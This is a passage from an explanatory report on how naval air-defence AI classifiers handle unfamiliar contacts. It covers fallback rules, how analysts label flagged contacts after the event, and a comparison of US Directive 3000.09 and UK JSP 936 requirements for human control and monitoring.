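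The commander has to choose a fallback for the use of weapons in advance. With the losses assumed in the earlier example, firing without review has a lower expected loss than holding fire only when the probability of a missile exceeds 51%. On a quiet patrol almost every flag is false, so holding fire is clearly the better fallback. During an attack by many missiles, the probability for a fast contact closing on the ship could be well above 51%, and holding fire could lose the ship. The fallback therefore has to change with the declared state of the battle, and the crew must be able to see which one is in force.

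One possible fallback is to use simple rules based on measurements that remain trustworthy, such as whether the contact is closing and how soon it will arrive. Returning control to the classifier would be a poor fallback, since the detector flagged the contact because the classifier's label might be wrong. The simple rules can also be wrong, as when Patriot's broad missile criteria led it to classify the Tornado as a missile.

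### Labelling flagged contacts ashore

After the event, analysts have more time to examine a flagged contact than the crew had. They need the original measurements, the software version, everything the display showed, the operator's answer and how long the operator took to give it. The response time matters because an answer given after 3 seconds may mean only that the operator dismissed the message.

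The operator's answer should not automatically become the training label. Suppose operators accept the classifier's label in 90 of 100 flagged cases because they have no time to check. Those 90 labels would then look like human judgements in the next training set, although they came from the classifier. Analysts can avoid this by labelling a contact before they see the classifier's or the operator's answer.

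Analysts should also examine a random sample of contacts that the detector did not flag, because reviewing only flagged contacts reveals false alarms but not the unfamiliar contacts that the detector missed. If 300 randomly chosen unflagged contacts include nothing unfamiliar, analysts can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged contacts are unfamiliar. Among 10,000 unflagged contacts a day, almost 100 could still be unfamiliar, so the check is useful mainly for detecting large failures.

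### What US and British rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

The Department of Defense's directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also mentioned adaptive adversaries, but it required tests to "ensure" the result. Scharre (2023) calls the new wording softer. It is also closer to what a test can achieve, because trials without a miss can only put an upper limit on the miss rate. The directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

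The rule on further operator input applies only when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other operational limits that its commander and operator intended. The weapon must then end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". An unfamiliar contact inside those limits does not trigger the rule. A navy could change this by making familiarity one of the limits, so that the weapon would have to end the engagement or get an operator's decision when a contact was flagged. This would protect a misidentified airliner, but it would be dangerous if the contact was a new missile and no operator responded.

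The directive addresses both dangers. Its definition of "failure" includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a system that never fired would not satisfy it.

Many shipboard systems are exempt from the directive's review by senior officials. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that identify contacts for an operator who then selects the target. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships from time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging materiel targets. Exempt systems therefore skip a check that matters for distribution shift, in which the reviewers verify before fielding that a monitoring regime can identify changes in "data inputs". The directive still requires monitoring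 of all the weapons it covers for changes in their design or operational environment. For those with AI, it also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data.

Outsiders cannot check how the review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

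The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 one. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions.

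The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The difference is large for a missile that leaves 15 seconds for review, because the operator would have that time to stop a shot under the quoted passage, but to approve one under the official's description.

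JSP 936 is more specific about unfamiliar inputs. It states that a project must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design". The policy uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It acknowledges that nobody is likely to identify all such inputs in advance. A navy can reasonably expect an opponent to build a new missile, but it cannot predict what the missile's echo will look like. The wording does not specify how many kinds of unfamiliar input a demonstration must include.

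| Question | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UK JSP 936 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What human role is required? | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | Meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context |
| What about an opponent's actions? | Testing against adaptive adversaries and their practicable countermeasures | Analysis of reasonable security threats, with suitable safeguards |
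| What about unfamiliar inputs? | Unanticipated situations count as a possible cause of failure | A defined and demonstrated response to reasonably expected ones |
| When must the system stop or ask? | When it cannot complete an engagement within the intended limits | When its behaviour goes outside acceptable bounds, it must leave service until reviewed |

JSP 936 also requires performance targets for the AI's operating context. Where AI replaces or supplements people or older software, the project must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. This could prevent misleading comparisons, since a classifier that beats an unaided operator on familiar aircraft may do worse than the operator on a new weapon. But the cover note describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

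Evidence about compliance is limited and mixed. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, as the policy requires. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. Without monitoring after deployment, nobody would know when the thresholds for flagging contacts were out of date.

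A navy could test whether review improves crews' decisions by giving two groups of watch teams the same recorded attacks in real time and showing flags to only one group. Appointing officials and writing requirements cannot establish this. The recordings would include weapons unfamiliar to both the software and the crews, as well as familiar aircraft seen through faulty sensors. If flags raised the share of correct and timely decisions from 70% to 85%, the navy would need about 120 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same team are not independent, so the navy would need more than that.
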